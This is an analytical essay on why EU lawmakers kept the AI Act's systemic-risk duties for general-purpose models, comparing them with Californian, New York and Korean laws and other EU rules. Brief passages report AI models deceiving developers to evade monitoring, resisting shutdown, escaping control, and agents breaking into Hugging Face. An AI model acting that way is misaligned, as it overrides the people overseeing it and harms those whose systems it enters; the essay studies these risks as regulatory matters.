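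Some wording in the new documents seems to come from the Code. The Code requires signatories to explain to the AI Office why "the systemic risks stemming from the model are acceptable". OpenAI promises to document a justification in exactly these words, and Google uses the same phrase without the word "systemic". OpenAI also adopts the Code's "lighter-touch model evaluations" at "trigger points". Google's overlap is stronger evidence of borrowing, because its framework is not presented as a compliance document. Its footnote on the wider debate over safety frameworks links to a British government paper and to work by METR, Anthropic and OpenAI, but not to the Code.

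Harmful manipulation provides better evidence than copied wording that the Code changed what companies do. It is the one mandatory risk that none of the three companies seems to have covered just before the Code came out. OpenAI had dropped manipulation from its Preparedness Framework's risk categories in April 2025, according to Marchetti's *OpenAI Publishes Frontier Governance Framework Aligning with California and EU AI Regulations*. Google added the risk in September, two months after the Code, and told a reporter that it had developed a new suite of evaluations for it (Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025)). Anthropic did not mention manipulation when it announced its compliance framework in December, but by July 2026 it included manipulation in its description of the same framework.

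OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory", publishes no tiers for it, and argues that monitoring after release deals with many of these risks better than testing before release. This falls short of the Code, unless the unredacted version that OpenAI must give the AI Office contains more. If the EU repealed Article 55, this work would probably be among the first that OpenAI dropped.

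The manipulation tier appeared in the Code before companies adopted it, the reverse of what happened with the other tiers. Developers therefore have something to gain from repeal, which makes their silence harder to explain by the low cost of compliance alone, though the saving may be too small to justify a campaign.

### Where the Code went further

The Code's rules on internal governance also went beyond what some companies had. Signatories are expected to assign someone, such as a head of internal audit, to check whether the company's risk management is adequate. When the Future of Life Institute compared company frameworks with the Code in November 2025, it found no audit function in Meta's or xAI's, while Google's mentioned auditing only as one possible safeguard. Anthropic and OpenAI provided for audits, but mainly of their security. Google's and Meta's frameworks also included no internal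 channels for staff to raise concerns and no protection against retaliation, although the companies may have such rules in other documents.

This part of the Code was modelled on industries other than AI. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) relates the Code's three measures on responsibility, resources and risk culture to best practices in other safety-critical industries. The Commission published the report on 28 October 2026, more than fifteen months after the Code. It includes a detailed checklist and was written because signatories needed clarification, above all on how to divide responsibility. Companies are unlikely to have finished implementing a requirement that the Commission was still explaining.

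OpenAI has responded by making its Irish subsidiary the formal provider of its systemic-risk models in the EU and having the subsidiary's board oversee the risks. Google added a governance section in April 2026. The GovAI commentary calls the section thin because it does not name who makes which decision or who can block a release.

Changes to security may have been more expensive. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* cites a study that found companies had kept their voluntary promises unevenly and had done least to secure their model weights. A legal duty could therefore make more difference to security than to testing. Google's earlier frameworks recommended a security standard called Level 2 for models that reached its misuse thresholds. The April 2026 version raises this to "Level 2+", which adds protection against insiders and well-resourced attackers other than states. Examples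 include background checks, a dedicated insider-risk team and round-the-clock incident response. The Code requires companies to plan for both kinds of attacker. Still, Google has strong commercial reasons to prevent the theft of its models, and would presumably keep most of these measures if the EU duty disappeared.

A framework that matches the Code on paper may commit a company to little in practice. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve frameworks against 65 weighted criteria and gave them low marks. Many commitments were so vague that outsiders could not predict what a company would decide or tell whether it had kept its word. Some developers may have accepted Article 55 because they expected such commitments to satisfy it. If the AI Office demanded more, they would face new costs and might start to oppose the duties.

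Most of the public changes also came too late to influence the Commission's proposal. Google revised its framework once between the Code's publication in July 2025 and the proposal on 19 November. Anthropic published its compliance framework a month after the proposal, and OpenAI published its own on 28 May 2026, three weeks after negotiators reached a deal. The AI Office may have seen earlier, confidential versions, because signatories must give it their frameworks soon after notifying it of a new model.

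### What compliance costs

There seems to be no reliable public figure for what the systemic-risk duties cost a developer. Meta, which wanted the duties deleted, estimated millions of euros per release and tens of technical staff but gave no breakdown. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI give no amounts in their frameworks. The Code acknowledges that managing systemic risk merits "significant investment of time and resources", but its drafters did not estimate how much.

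Even an accurate total would not show what the EU duties add. Z.ai, which has not signed the Code, told the Future of Life Institute that it has 20 to 30 technical staff in its safety teams, about the order of magnitude Meta gave for compliance. The two figures may cover different work, but they suggest that a developer could employ dozens of people on safety without signing the Code. Isolating the cost of Article 55 would require knowing which of those staff the developer would move to other work after repeal.

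OpenAI says it will assess its framework every twelve months and publish its reasons for any material changes within 30 days. Every six months, it will also decide whether to update the model report for its most capable models. It won't consider an update necessary if the model's capabilities haven't materially changed, if OpenAI plans to release a more capable model in less than a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe or safer under the Code. A company that releases models in quick succession can therefore often skip the update.

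Drafting the documents probably costs little. METR (2025) offers a sample framework, based mainly on the Code's safety chapter, that any company can copy for free. It contains example language and placeholders, though METR warns that it may not fully satisfy the Code. Companies also chose to do some of the extra paperwork. The GovAI commentary argues that Anthropic and OpenAI did not need separate compliance frameworks, and tentatively welcomes Google's decision to do without one. A separate document does let a company revise its voluntary policy without changing what it has promised regulators.

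The differences between Anthropic's voluntary policy and its compliance framework show some of what the law adds. Anthropic revised the voluntary policy in February 2026, and by July its thresholds covered chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings and automated research. The compliance framework also covers cyberattacks, radiological and nuclear threats, and manipulation. Anthropic says it studies cybersecurity and some other risks outside both documents, so it would not necessarily stop that work if the law were repealed, but it could do so without breaking its own policy's thresholds. The EU duties therefore overlap heavily with a developer's own practice today, but the developer could reduce that overlap fairly easily.

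Article 55 could also delay European releases, but none of the three companies attributes a delay to it in its framework or its statements about the Code. Such delays are hard to count, because developers now restrict some models everywhere. Anthropic, for example, gave access to Mythos Preview to the partners in a programme for defensive cybersecurity and to more than 40 other organisations. A European company may therefore lack access to a model for reasons other than EU law.

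### Support, or only acceptance

It is unclear whether any developer publicly defended Article 55 while the AI Omnibus was under negotiation. Anthropic came closest before the negotiations began. In July 2025, the month of the "Stop the Clock" letter, it said that the Code advanced principles it had long championed, and that the Act and the Code would help Europe benefit from AI "if thoughtfully implemented". It also asked for flexibility, since the industry was still developing ways to assess some of the risks in the Code. Its statement did not mention the campaign for a pause.

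In December 2025, during the negotiations, Anthropic made a stronger argument, but in defense of California's new statute. It said the law would prevent companies from quietly abandoning their safety commitments as competition intensified. The same reasoning would support Article 55, since a developer that intends to keep testing its models has an interest in making its competitors do so too. Google DeepMind likewise writes that some safeguards are much less valuable to society unless the whole industry adopts them. But Anthropic's statement called for an American federal standard, and Google DeepMind drew no conclusion about EU law.

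OpenAI praised the Code on 31 July 2026 in *Advancing responsible AI across Europe* (2026), which describes how the company had contributed to it and endorsed it. The AI Omnibus had already been in force for four days, so this praise is weak evidence that OpenAI would have defended the duties when lawmakers could still have cut them.

Other signatories had recently criticised the EU's AI rules. Mistral and Black Forest Labs signed the July 2025 letter asking for a two-year delay to the model duties, and both have since signed the Code. OpenAI signed the Code within months of urging the EU to "reset and rethink" its approach to AI regulation. These companies may have changed their minds after reading the final Code. They may equally have disliked the duties as much as before and signed because the Code was the easiest way to show compliance once the duties applied.

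## What other jurisdictions had enacted, and when

The lock-in explanation also depends on foreign law. If California, New York or South Korea would make developers do much of the same work anyway, repealing Article 55 would spare them little work. But a foreign law can have helped preserve the EU duties only if it existed, or developers could count on it, when the EU decided to keep them. The Commission made that decision in November 2025, when it proposed no changes to the duties, and Parliament and the Council confirmed it in their May 2026 deal.

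### Enacted, but not yet in force

Three laws outside the EU impose duties similar to those in Article 55. One is California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes it as the first American law on the safety of the most advanced models. Another is New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. The law-firm alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* traces its slow passage. The third, South Korea's AI Basic Act, is a general law on AI, like the EU's. It requires developers of systems above a compute threshold to assess and reduce risks and to set up a process for handling safety incidents.

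| Date | In the EU | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| 1 August 2024 | AI Act enters into force | |
| December 2024 | | South Korea's parliament passes the AI Basic Act |
| June 2025 | | New York's legislature passes the RAISE Act |
| 10 July 2025 | Code of Practice comes out | |
| 2 August 2025 | Model duties begin | |
| 29 September 2025 | | California's governor signs SB 53 |
| 19 November 2025 | Commission proposes the AI Omnibus | |
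| 19 December 2025 | | New York's governor signs the RAISE Act |
| 1 January 2026 | | SB 53 takes effect |
| 22 January 2026 | | AI Basic Act takes effect |
| 27 March 2026 | | New York's governor signs amendments to the RAISE Act |
| Early May 2026 | Negotiators agree on the AI Omnibus | |
| 8 July 2026 | AI Omnibus adopted | |
| 1 January 2027 | | RAISE Act takes effect |

None of the three foreign laws applied on the day of the Commission's proposal. Two had been enacted and were due to take effect within about two months. The third was awaiting a decision by New York's governor, who could still veto it. In 2024, California Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed SB 1047, a stricter forerunner of SB 53.

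By the time of the May deal, the Californian and Korean laws were in force and New York's would follow unless someone stopped it. Foreign law could therefore have influenced Parliament and the Council more than it influenced the Commission.

The dates pose another problem for the lock-in explanation. Apart from Meta, the companies and associations whose demands are public had stopped asking for a delay to the model duties by about mid-September 2025, before Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September. Developers may have expected the law, since the bill dated from January, but after the 2024 veto they could hardly rely on it being signed. They could count on the Korean law, but a developer would probably give up the Korean market more readily than the Californian one.

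California's SB 53 had been in force for almost three months when Meta asked again, in March 2026, for a pause of the EU AI Act's duties on general-purpose models. Meta's revenue is far above the threshold for SB 53's full duties, so the company would have to meet them for any model above the law's compute threshold.

### What California and New York require

Both states regulate fewer models than the EU. *California Senate Bill 53* (2025) defines a "frontier model" as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting any later fine-tuning, which is ten times the EU's threshold. The imaginary model in the earlier example, trained with 3 × 10^25 operations, would fall under Article 55 but under neither state law. If it was its developer's largest model, an EU repeal would free the developer from all duties of this kind except any that South Korea imposed.

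Most of the duties apply only to "large" developers, those with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. A smaller developer of a frontier model must still publish some basic facts about it, report critical incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

A large developer must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must cover ten subjects, including capability thresholds, safeguards, assessment by outsiders, the security of unreleased model weights and the risks of models the company uses only internally. The law sets no minimum standard for any of these subjects. A company may change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

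With each new frontier model, the developer must publish a summary of its risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, it must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from internal use. It must also give employees who work on these risks an anonymous way to raise concerns. The Code of Practice includes a similar provision.

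New York ended up with nearly the same law as California. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act, she objected that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She had already agreed changes with the legislature. The amendments made the law milder while the EU was negotiating the AI Omnibus. They replaced the compute-based definition of large developers with California's revenue threshold. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that they also cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million, and for any later violation from $30 million to $3 million.

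Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) notes that a few differences from California's law remain. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) sets a deadline of 72 hours for reporting incidents, instead of 15 days. Large developers must also file a statement naming their owners and contacts, and pay a share of the cost of supervision. A new office in the state's financial regulator can write further rules, including one requiring developers to send it their frameworks. Senator Gounardes, who introduced the amendments, has also introduced a bill on third-party verification of whether developers follow their frameworks.

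Both legislatures justified their laws in the opening findings by saying that the major developers had already made safety frameworks an industry practice, but that not all of them disclosed enough. Neither set of findings mentions the AI Act or the Code, so they are poor evidence for the Brussels effect. The American laws, like the Code, build on what developers were already doing.

### What would remain after an EU repeal

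The last column of this table assumes a large developer with a model above 10^26 operations that it offers in both states.

| Subject | EU: Article 55 and the Code | California | New York, from 2027 | If the EU repealed its duties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published framework | Full text to the AI Office; public summary only where needed | Must publish and follow it | Same | Still binding |
| Risk assessment | Four mandatory risks; release only if risks are acceptable | Published summaries for three kinds of catastrophe | Same | Partly binding; manipulation drops out |
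| Evaluation | State-of-the-art tests, including adversarial ones | As the developer's framework provides | Same | No outside standard |
| Incident reporting | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the Code | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at risk | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are at risk | Binding for the gravest incidents |
| Security | Adequate protection of model and infrastructure | As the developer's framework provides | Same | No outside standard |
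| Penalties | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover | Up to $1 million per violation | Up to $1 million, then $3 million | Much lower |

State and EU requirements overlap most on frameworks. Under state law, a developer would still have to write one and, unlike under the Code, would always have to publish it. On testing and security, the states enforce whatever the company has promised. Skipping a test that the framework requires before each release is a violation, unless the company first removes the test from the framework and explains why. Article 55, by contrast, requires the company to evaluate its models by the state of the art, regardless of its own policy.

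The states also define danger more narrowly. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as the risk that a model will contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model must do so by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, escaping the control of its developer or user, or committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight. The definition does not list harmful manipulation, one of the Code's four mandatory risks, so developers could drop their recent work on it after a repeal.

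The payroll attack in the earlier example shows the same gap in incident reporting. Criminals directed that attack and the damage was far less than $1 billion, so the model's developer would not have had to report it to California or New York, even if the model had been above the state threshold. A signatory of the Code, however, had five days to report it to the AI Office.

The states go further than the AI Act in one respect. They count it as a critical incident if a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, and thereby shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This applies even if nobody is harmed, whereas the AI Act's definition of a serious incident requires harm.

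Even where the duties match, a developer has to report separately under EU and state law. Each state may accept incident reports made under a federal rule in place of its own, but neither state's law allows this for reports made under an EU rule. Ending the EU duty would therefore spare a developer one set of reports. Neither state has an equivalent of the unredacted model reports that go to the AI Office.

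The largest difference is in enforcement. For a company with $20 billion in annual revenue, the EU's 3% ceiling is $600 million, equal to the maximum penalties for 600 violations of the Californian law. The Commission can also demand access to a model and have it taken off the market. In California, employees can sue under SB 53's whistleblower rules, but only the attorney general can seek civil penalties for breaches of its safety duties. The California Attorney General's Office sued OpenAI in November 2026 for allegedly misleading and endangering the public by testing advanced models without adequate safeguards, according to the office's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026). Such accusations need not rest on SB 53, however.

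In the cost model used earlier, the overlap is therefore high for documents and lower for anything an outside authority can check or require. Developers that already test carefully for their own reasons might not notice an EU repeal for a year or two. But a developer that wanted to test less would gain much more freedom from a repeal, and it could use most of that freedom without breaking American law.

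### No sign that lawmakers relied on foreign law

Nothing in the official explanation of the AI Omnibus suggests that foreign laws were a reason for keeping the model duties. The explanatory memorandum and the 26 recitals of the European Commission's proposal cite no law from outside the EU. The memorandum discusses how the proposal fits with other EU policies and what the EU could save.

In October 2025, Meta complained to the Commission that other governments regulated AI more lightly. Governor Newsom had signed California's SB 53 two weeks earlier. If the Commission had seen that law as a reason to hold firm, it could easily have mentioned it in reply.

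Governments do not seem to have been thinking about foreign laws either. When the Council of the EU collected written comments in February 2026, seven of the 21 governments that replied made general remarks, and all seven kept to European matters such as the timetable and the proposed bans. Germany also referred to an October position paper and to earlier comments, where it may have said more. The final law's recitals do not mention Article 55 or cite foreign laws as a reason for keeping its duties.

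This omission counts against the idea that lawmakers left the duties alone because they looked abroad and saw that a repeal would achieve little. It matters less if lock-in works through companies, because lawmakers could then notice that few developers were complaining without knowing anything about California. Someone may also have made the argument about foreign laws in a parliamentary debate or in the trilogues, but if it had been a major consideration, the Commission would probably have mentioned it in its own account of the proposal.

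### Washington against the states

The overlapping American state laws were also less secure than their dates suggest. On 11 December 2025, three weeks after the Commission's proposal, President Trump signed an executive order telling federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that stood in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). An executive order cannot repeal state laws, but Congress can override them, and SB 53 provides that it gives way to federal law.

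In June 2026, between the deal on the AI Omnibus and Parliament's final vote, US Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published a draft bill. It would bar states for three years from making or enforcing laws that target the development of AI models, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. In return, large developers would have to address and disclose catastrophic risks under federal law. A safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

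A later Senate draft was tougher on developers. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a bill that would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models, again while overriding state laws. In late September, *'Dumbfounds us all'* (News From The States, 2026) described Congress as unlikely to act on AI's larger dangers before the November elections.

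If Congress or the courts removed the state laws and put nothing in their place, the EU duties would be almost the only ones left, and a developer would have much more to gain from their repeal. Under either of the two drafts, federal duties would replace the state ones, so the overlap with Article 55 would survive. Under the Senate draft, it might well increase.

Developers' behaviour after the executive order is a modest test of whether SB 53 was the main thing keeping them quiet in Brussels. If it was, a threat to SB 53 should have made some of them speak up. But neither OpenAI's paper of January 2026 nor DIGITALEUROPE's of February asked for a pause of the model duties. The developers may have doubted that the order would succeed, but their restraint fits better with reasons that did not depend on American law, such as their own testing programmes or their having signed the Code.

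### The EU's search for a global agreement

In the autumn of 2026, European leaders were still seeking international agreement on AI, which suggests they did not think other countries had caught up. In September António Costa, the president of the European Council, called at the United Nations for global AI rules and wanted the UN to play a central part in setting them (The Brussels Times, *EU calls for global AI rules and UN reform amid rising conflicts*, 2026). Henna Virkkunen promised to keep seeking an international agreement on AI security despite American resistance (Uuk, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, 2026). The EU also backed a plan by Finland and Norway, with 20 other countries, for an international body to monitor AI safety.

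EU leaders held their first in-depth discussion of AI on 13 November at a meeting in Dublin. They mostly discussed investment and competitiveness, but Costa stressed international cooperation and said that the EU would return to the issue in February 2027 (Xinhua, *Roundup*, 2026). Later that month the Financial Times reported a renewed push for a global pact. Uuk (2026) summarises the reasoning in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, saying that Democrats had won both chambers of Congress and Brussels hoped a weaker Trump and public anger at technology companies would make agreement easier. Ursula von der Leyen saw a chance to discuss the matter with Congress but expected it to take time, while Virkkunen was working through the G7, the G20 and the UN.

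The EU was warning that fierce competition led companies to release powerful models without enough safety testing. Officials would have had less reason to hurry if they thought that California and New York had already secured similar duties. But some of what the EU wanted went well beyond Article 55. Virkkunen argued that incidents such as the break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 often cross borders and are likely to happen again. Similar laws in two American states would not give the EU a way to deal with such incidents jointly.

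These statements also date from after the incidents of summer 2026, so they are a poor guide to what the Commission believed a year earlier. According to Uuk, the New York Times reported in September 2026 that von der Leyen and her commissioners had not decided whether to tighten AI regulation, partly because doing so could hurt the EU economically and geopolitically if other countries did not follow. The Commission evidently worries about acting alone when it considers new duties. In November 2025 it kept the existing duties when none of the three foreign laws had taken effect.

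## Other EU laws that companies had already prepared for

Almost nine months before the Commission proposed the AI Omnibus, it proposed cutting back two sustainability laws for which large companies had already prepared. Some of those companies publicly asked the EU to leave the laws alone, citing the money they had spent. No model developer is known to have made such a request about Article 55 during the negotiations. The sustainability laws are therefore a better test of the popular version of the lock-in explanation than the AI literacy duty is. The EU also postponed its deforestation law twice and dropped the AI Liability Directive before anyone had to comply, which allows further comparisons.

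### Sustainability reporting and due diligence

The Corporate Sustainability Reporting Directive requires companies to publish information about their effects on people and the environment, and about the risks they face from problems such as extreme weather. The Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive requires very large companies to look for and address human-rights abuses and environmental damage in their business and supply chains. Because both are directives, Member States have to write them into national law.

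The reporting duties had already taken effect at the start of 2024 for large public-interest companies, such as listed firms and banks, with more than 500 employees, and the first reports came out in 2025, according to ESG Today's *EU to Exempt 80% of Companies from CSRD Sustainability Reporting Requirements*. The due diligence directive was newer, and no company had to comply with it yet. It passed into law on 24 May 2024 after two years of negotiation, according to Clifford Chance's *Omnibus I* (2026), and the Commission proposed to change it nine months later.

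On 17 January 2025, a group of companies and associations asked the Commission to promise publicly that it would not reopen either law. ESG Today's *Nestlé, Unilever, Mars Warn Against Revisiting EU Sustainability Reporting* lists Ferrero, Primark, L'Occitane, Signify and DP World among the other signatories. The signatories said that parts of the legislation were in force and that companies had "already invested significant resources" in it, though they gave no sum. They wanted the Commission to provide practical guidance on due diligence. The text of their request is in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Major businesses urge Commission to ensure 'Omnibus' approach will not allow renegotiation* (2025).

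Other groups made the same request. Three days later, Mondelez and Hershey joined Nestlé, Mars and Ferrero in asking the EU not to modify any part of the due diligence directive (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Cocoa Coalition publishes statement on 'Omnibus' proposal*, 2025). In the Netherlands, 40 companies wrote that it was important for their investments to "pay off" (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *40 companies express support for EU's sustainability and due diligence rules*).

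Nestlé and Unilever gave the Dutch newspaper NRC a better reason for speaking up than these sunk costs alone. Both feared losing a level playing field, according to the NRC report quoted in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Major businesses oppose weakening of European sustainability regulation amid Omnibus proposal*. A company that already checks its suppliers benefits when the law makes its competitors do so too.

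On 26 February 2025, the Commission proposed to limit reporting to companies with more than 1,000 employees, which would exempt about 80% of the companies covered, according to *Answer given by Ms Albuquerque on behalf of the European Commission* (2025). Euronews' *Commission delivers first phase of 'simplification' drive* (2025) reported that 10,000 companies would still be covered, which implies that the original law covered about 50,000. The Commission expected the whole package to save companies €6.4 billion a year, €4.4 billion of it from the reporting changes. It also proposed to delay reporting by two years for certain companies and due diligence by one year, as Steptoe's *EU Commission publishes Omnibus Directive* explains. The law firm CMS called the scope of the changes "unprecedented" in *Omnibus published*.

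Parliament and the Council then went further than the Commission had proposed, adding a turnover threshold for reporting and a second year of delay for due diligence. The final directive entered into force on 18 March 2026, according to DLA Piper's *EU Omnibus I Directive amending CSRD and CSDDD entered into force* (2026). The table takes its reporting thresholds from that article and its due diligence figures from Eubelius' *Omnibus I package*.

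| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting: EU companies covered | First group: more than 500 employees, and €25 million in assets or €50 million in turnover. Next group: generally more than 250 employees | More than 1,000 employees and more than €450 million in turnover |
| Due diligence: EU companies covered | More than 1,000 employees and more than €450 million in turnover | More than 5,000 employees and more than €1.5 billion in turnover |
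| Due diligence: deadline for national laws | 26 July 2026 | 26 July 2028 |

Companies still covered by the due diligence directive have until July 2029 to comply. Legislators also removed the EU's common rules on civil liability and capped penalties at 3% of worldwide turnover, according to EUbusiness' *EU to reduce sustainability reporting requirements for companies*.

A listed company with 700 employees and a turnover of €200 million, in a country that had put the reporting directive into national law, would have collected data on 2024 and published its first report in 2025. Mondaq's *The Omnibus saga comes to an end for now* describes an option that allows the company's government to exempt it for the financial years 2025 and 2026. After that, it falls below the new thresholds. Lawmakers therefore ended a duty that already applied to the company, after it had done the work to comply.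 This counts against both the popular version of lock-in and the explanation based on the calendar. It is stronger evidence against the calendar explanation than the AI literacy duty is, because lawmakers only softened that duty.

Nestlé and Unilever are far above the new thresholds and will still have to comply, but many of their smaller competitors will not. The companies that had prepared most therefore lost much of the level playing field they had wanted.

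This case counts less against the version of lock-in based on overlap. The January signatories wrote that the due diligence rules were based on international standards that many companies had followed for years. The law overlapped heavily with the signatories' existing practice, and they did not ask for relief, as the theory predicts. A company that had never examined its suppliers stood to save much more from relief. The best-prepared companies are a small minority under a law that covers tens of thousands, but developers with established safety programmes make up much of the group that Article 55 regulates.

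Overlap can also make a law easier to cut. One of Ursula von der Leyen's aims for the sustainability omnibus was to remove overlaps between EU laws, and the January signatories defended the due diligence directive by arguing that it added no overlapping reporting requirements. If two EU laws require the same work, lawmakers can cut one and present the change as simplification, as they did with machinery in the AI Omnibus. Overlap protects a rule only when the duty also comes from a source that EU lawmakers cannot change, such as a Californian statute or a company's own policy.

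### The deforestation regulation

The EU Deforestation Regulation covers cattle, cocoa, coffee, palm oil, soy, wood and rubber, along with products made from them, such as chocolate and furniture. Companies that put these products on the EU market must trace them to the plot of land where they were produced and show that nobody has cleared forest there since 2020. The regulation entered into force in June 2023, and its main duties were to begin at the end of December 2024.

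Compliance requires new systems outside the EU. A chocolate maker that buys Ghanaian cocoa needs to know which farms grew it, so Ghana mapped thousands of farms and linked their registration to export data. Ethiopia built a similar system for coffee, and Thailand built a single database for all seven commodities the law covers. By February 2026, at least 25 producer countries were running more than 60 government initiatives linked to the law, according to the European Commission's *Simplification review on the Regulation (EU) 2023/1115* (2026).

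This foreign adaptation is larger than anything governments are known to have done because of Article 55. However, California's SB 53 would still impose duties after an EU repeal, whereas these systems would impose none on importers. Ghana's database, for example, would still exist, but no European importer would have to use it.

Parliament and the Council postponed the EU Deforestation Regulation by a year in December 2024. In July 2025, agriculture ministers from 18 of the 27 Member States asked for simplification and a further delay, as Kroet and Genovese reported. In their letter, *Towards a further simplification of the EU Deforestation Regulation*, the ministers pointed out that Europe's forests had grown in recent decades. The 18 countries included Poland, Czechia and Sweden, whose governments had criticised the AI Act's timetable a few weeks earlier.

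Environment commissioner Jessika Roswall proposed the second delay in September 2025 because the Commission now expected far more traffic than the central IT system could handle. Companies were supposed to file statements about their products in this system, which had opened in December 2024.

Nestlé, Mars Wrigley, Ferrero, Olam Agri and others objected to another delay to the EU deforestation law (ESG Today's *Nestlé, Mars, Other Companies Warn Against Another Delay*). They and their suppliers had been investing to meet the 2025 deadline, and they expected a delay to cost them more. They proposed keeping the date, suspending fines for a short period, and excusing companies that could not file because the IT system had failed. In a later letter, they argued that a delay would punish companies that had invested and reward laggards (ESG Today's *Nestlé, Mars Warn that Delaying EU Deforestation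 Law Would Create Uncertainty, Disengagement*). On 17 November, a coalition of more than 30 companies and organisations repeated the call (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *30+ companies, organisations and multi-stakeholder groups*, 2025).

Two large companies, Mondelez and the coffee company Lavazza, disagreed and wanted a delay, according to The Grocer. Mondelez had joined other companies in defending the due diligence directive in January, so a company's support for one sustainability law did not reliably predict its view of the next.

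In December 2025, Parliament and the Council gave all businesses another year to comply with the EU's deforestation law. Large companies now have to comply from 30 December 2026 and most small ones from 30 June 2027. The European Parliament's *Deforestation law* explains that only the first company to put a product on the EU market has to file a full statement, and that the law no longer covers printed products. Small farmers and foresters in low-risk countries file a single simplified declaration.

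The IT problem fits the explanation based on compliance tools, but it probably wasn't the only reason for the delay. The companies had offered lawmakers a way to keep the date despite the faulty system, and the 18 ministers had asked for a postponement two months before Roswall raised the problem.

The European Commission later estimated that all the simplifications since 2023, including some it was still consulting on, would cut companies' recurring costs from €8.1 billion to €2.0 billion a year. The estimate leaves out one-off spending on IT systems, training and new procedures, because such spending can't be compared on an annual basis. The popular version of the lock-in argument is based on this one-off spending. The Commission measured what companies could still save, so it treated an importer that had already paid for a tracing system the same as one that had not started.

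Some signs suggest that the regulation has become harder to change. In October 2025, The Dairy Site's *Food giants urge EU to stick to deforestation law timeline* (2025) reported major opposition from industry. A year later, Bambridge-Sutton (2026), in *The EUDR is on the horizon*, found that most of the food industry supported the regulation and thought a third delay possible but unlikely. In its May 2026 review, the Commission declined to propose further changes to the main text, so that companies could rely on stable rules. By then, companies had gained another year to prepare, which may have strengthened their support. But the rules had also become much cheaper to follow, and the Commission cited the lower costs as one reason for its decision.

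### The AI Liability Directive

The Commission proposed the AI Liability Directive in September 2022 to help people who sue over harm caused by an AI system. They often can't see how the system works, so they struggle to prove what went wrong. Under the proposal, courts could have ordered AI providers to disclose evidence and, on certain conditions, presumed that the provider's fault had caused the harm, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission announced work programme including withdrawal of Artificial Intelligence liability directive*.

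In July 2024, the Commission sent Parliament and the Council a version of the AI liability proposal that was adapted to the finished AI Act and gave more responsibility to companies that use AI. On 11 February 2025, it listed the proposal for withdrawal because it saw "no foreseeable agreement". Bird & Bird's *Proposed EU AI liability rules withdrawn* describes both steps. Some lawmakers and governments tried to save the proposal, and a parliamentary committee voted to continue work on AI liability. Wiggin reports that Axel Voss, the German member of Parliament responsible for the file, accused the Commission of choosing a "Wild West approach that only benefits Big Tech". The Commission confirmed the formal withdrawal in the summer (Kroet, 2025, *EU Commission confirms ditching of AI liability and patents proposals*).

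The Commission can withdraw a proposal by itself, but it could not have repealed Article 55 alone. The usual bias toward the status quo therefore protected Article 55 and worked against the liability proposal. This complicates the popular lock-in explanation, which at first sight fits the withdrawal: nobody had needed to comply with the proposal, so companies had no investment to protect and none of them defended it.

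The proposal also faced problems unrelated to how much companies had prepared. Voss himself had worried in 2024 that it overlapped with the EU's new product liability rules, though he thought those rules left enough gaps to justify continuing. IAPP's *European Commission withdraws AI Liability Directive from consideration* notes that the governments could not agree and that the technology industry was pressing for simpler regulation. Lawmakers also cut laws that companies had spent heavily on, so the lack of spending on this one explains little about its withdrawal.

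### How Article 55 differed

The table gives the position at the time of the main decision on each law. For the systemic-risk duties, that decision was the Commission's proposal of November 2025.

| | Sustainability directives | Deforestation regulation | AI Liability Directive | Systemic-risk duties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Money already spent | Significant, according to companies; no total | Significant, according to companies; no total | No compliance spending required | Unknown; leading developers had testing programmes |
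| Companies bound | About 50,000 for reporting, European and foreign | About 352,000 importers, plus EU producers and traders | None yet; potentially AI providers and users across the economy | Probably 5 to 15, the largest mostly American |
| Organised opposition in Europe | Probably strong, though large brands defended the laws | 18 governments and much of industry | Governments divided; industry wanted simpler rules | Broad in July 2025, much weaker from September |
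| Compliance tools | Reporting standards ready; due diligence guidance missing | IT system open but short of capacity | None needed yet | Code of Practice ready |
| Foreign equivalents | International standards that many companies followed | Tracing systems built for the EU law | Overlap mainly with the EU's own product liability rules | Californian and Korean laws enacted but not yet in force |
| Outcome | Most companies released from reporting; due diligence narrowed and delayed | Delayed twice and simplified | Withdrawn | Unchanged |

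Companies had spent money preparing for the sustainability and deforestation rules and defended them more openly than developers defended Article 55, but lawmakers still cut or delayed those rules. Earlier spending therefore does not explain why lawmakers kept the duties on general-purpose AI models.

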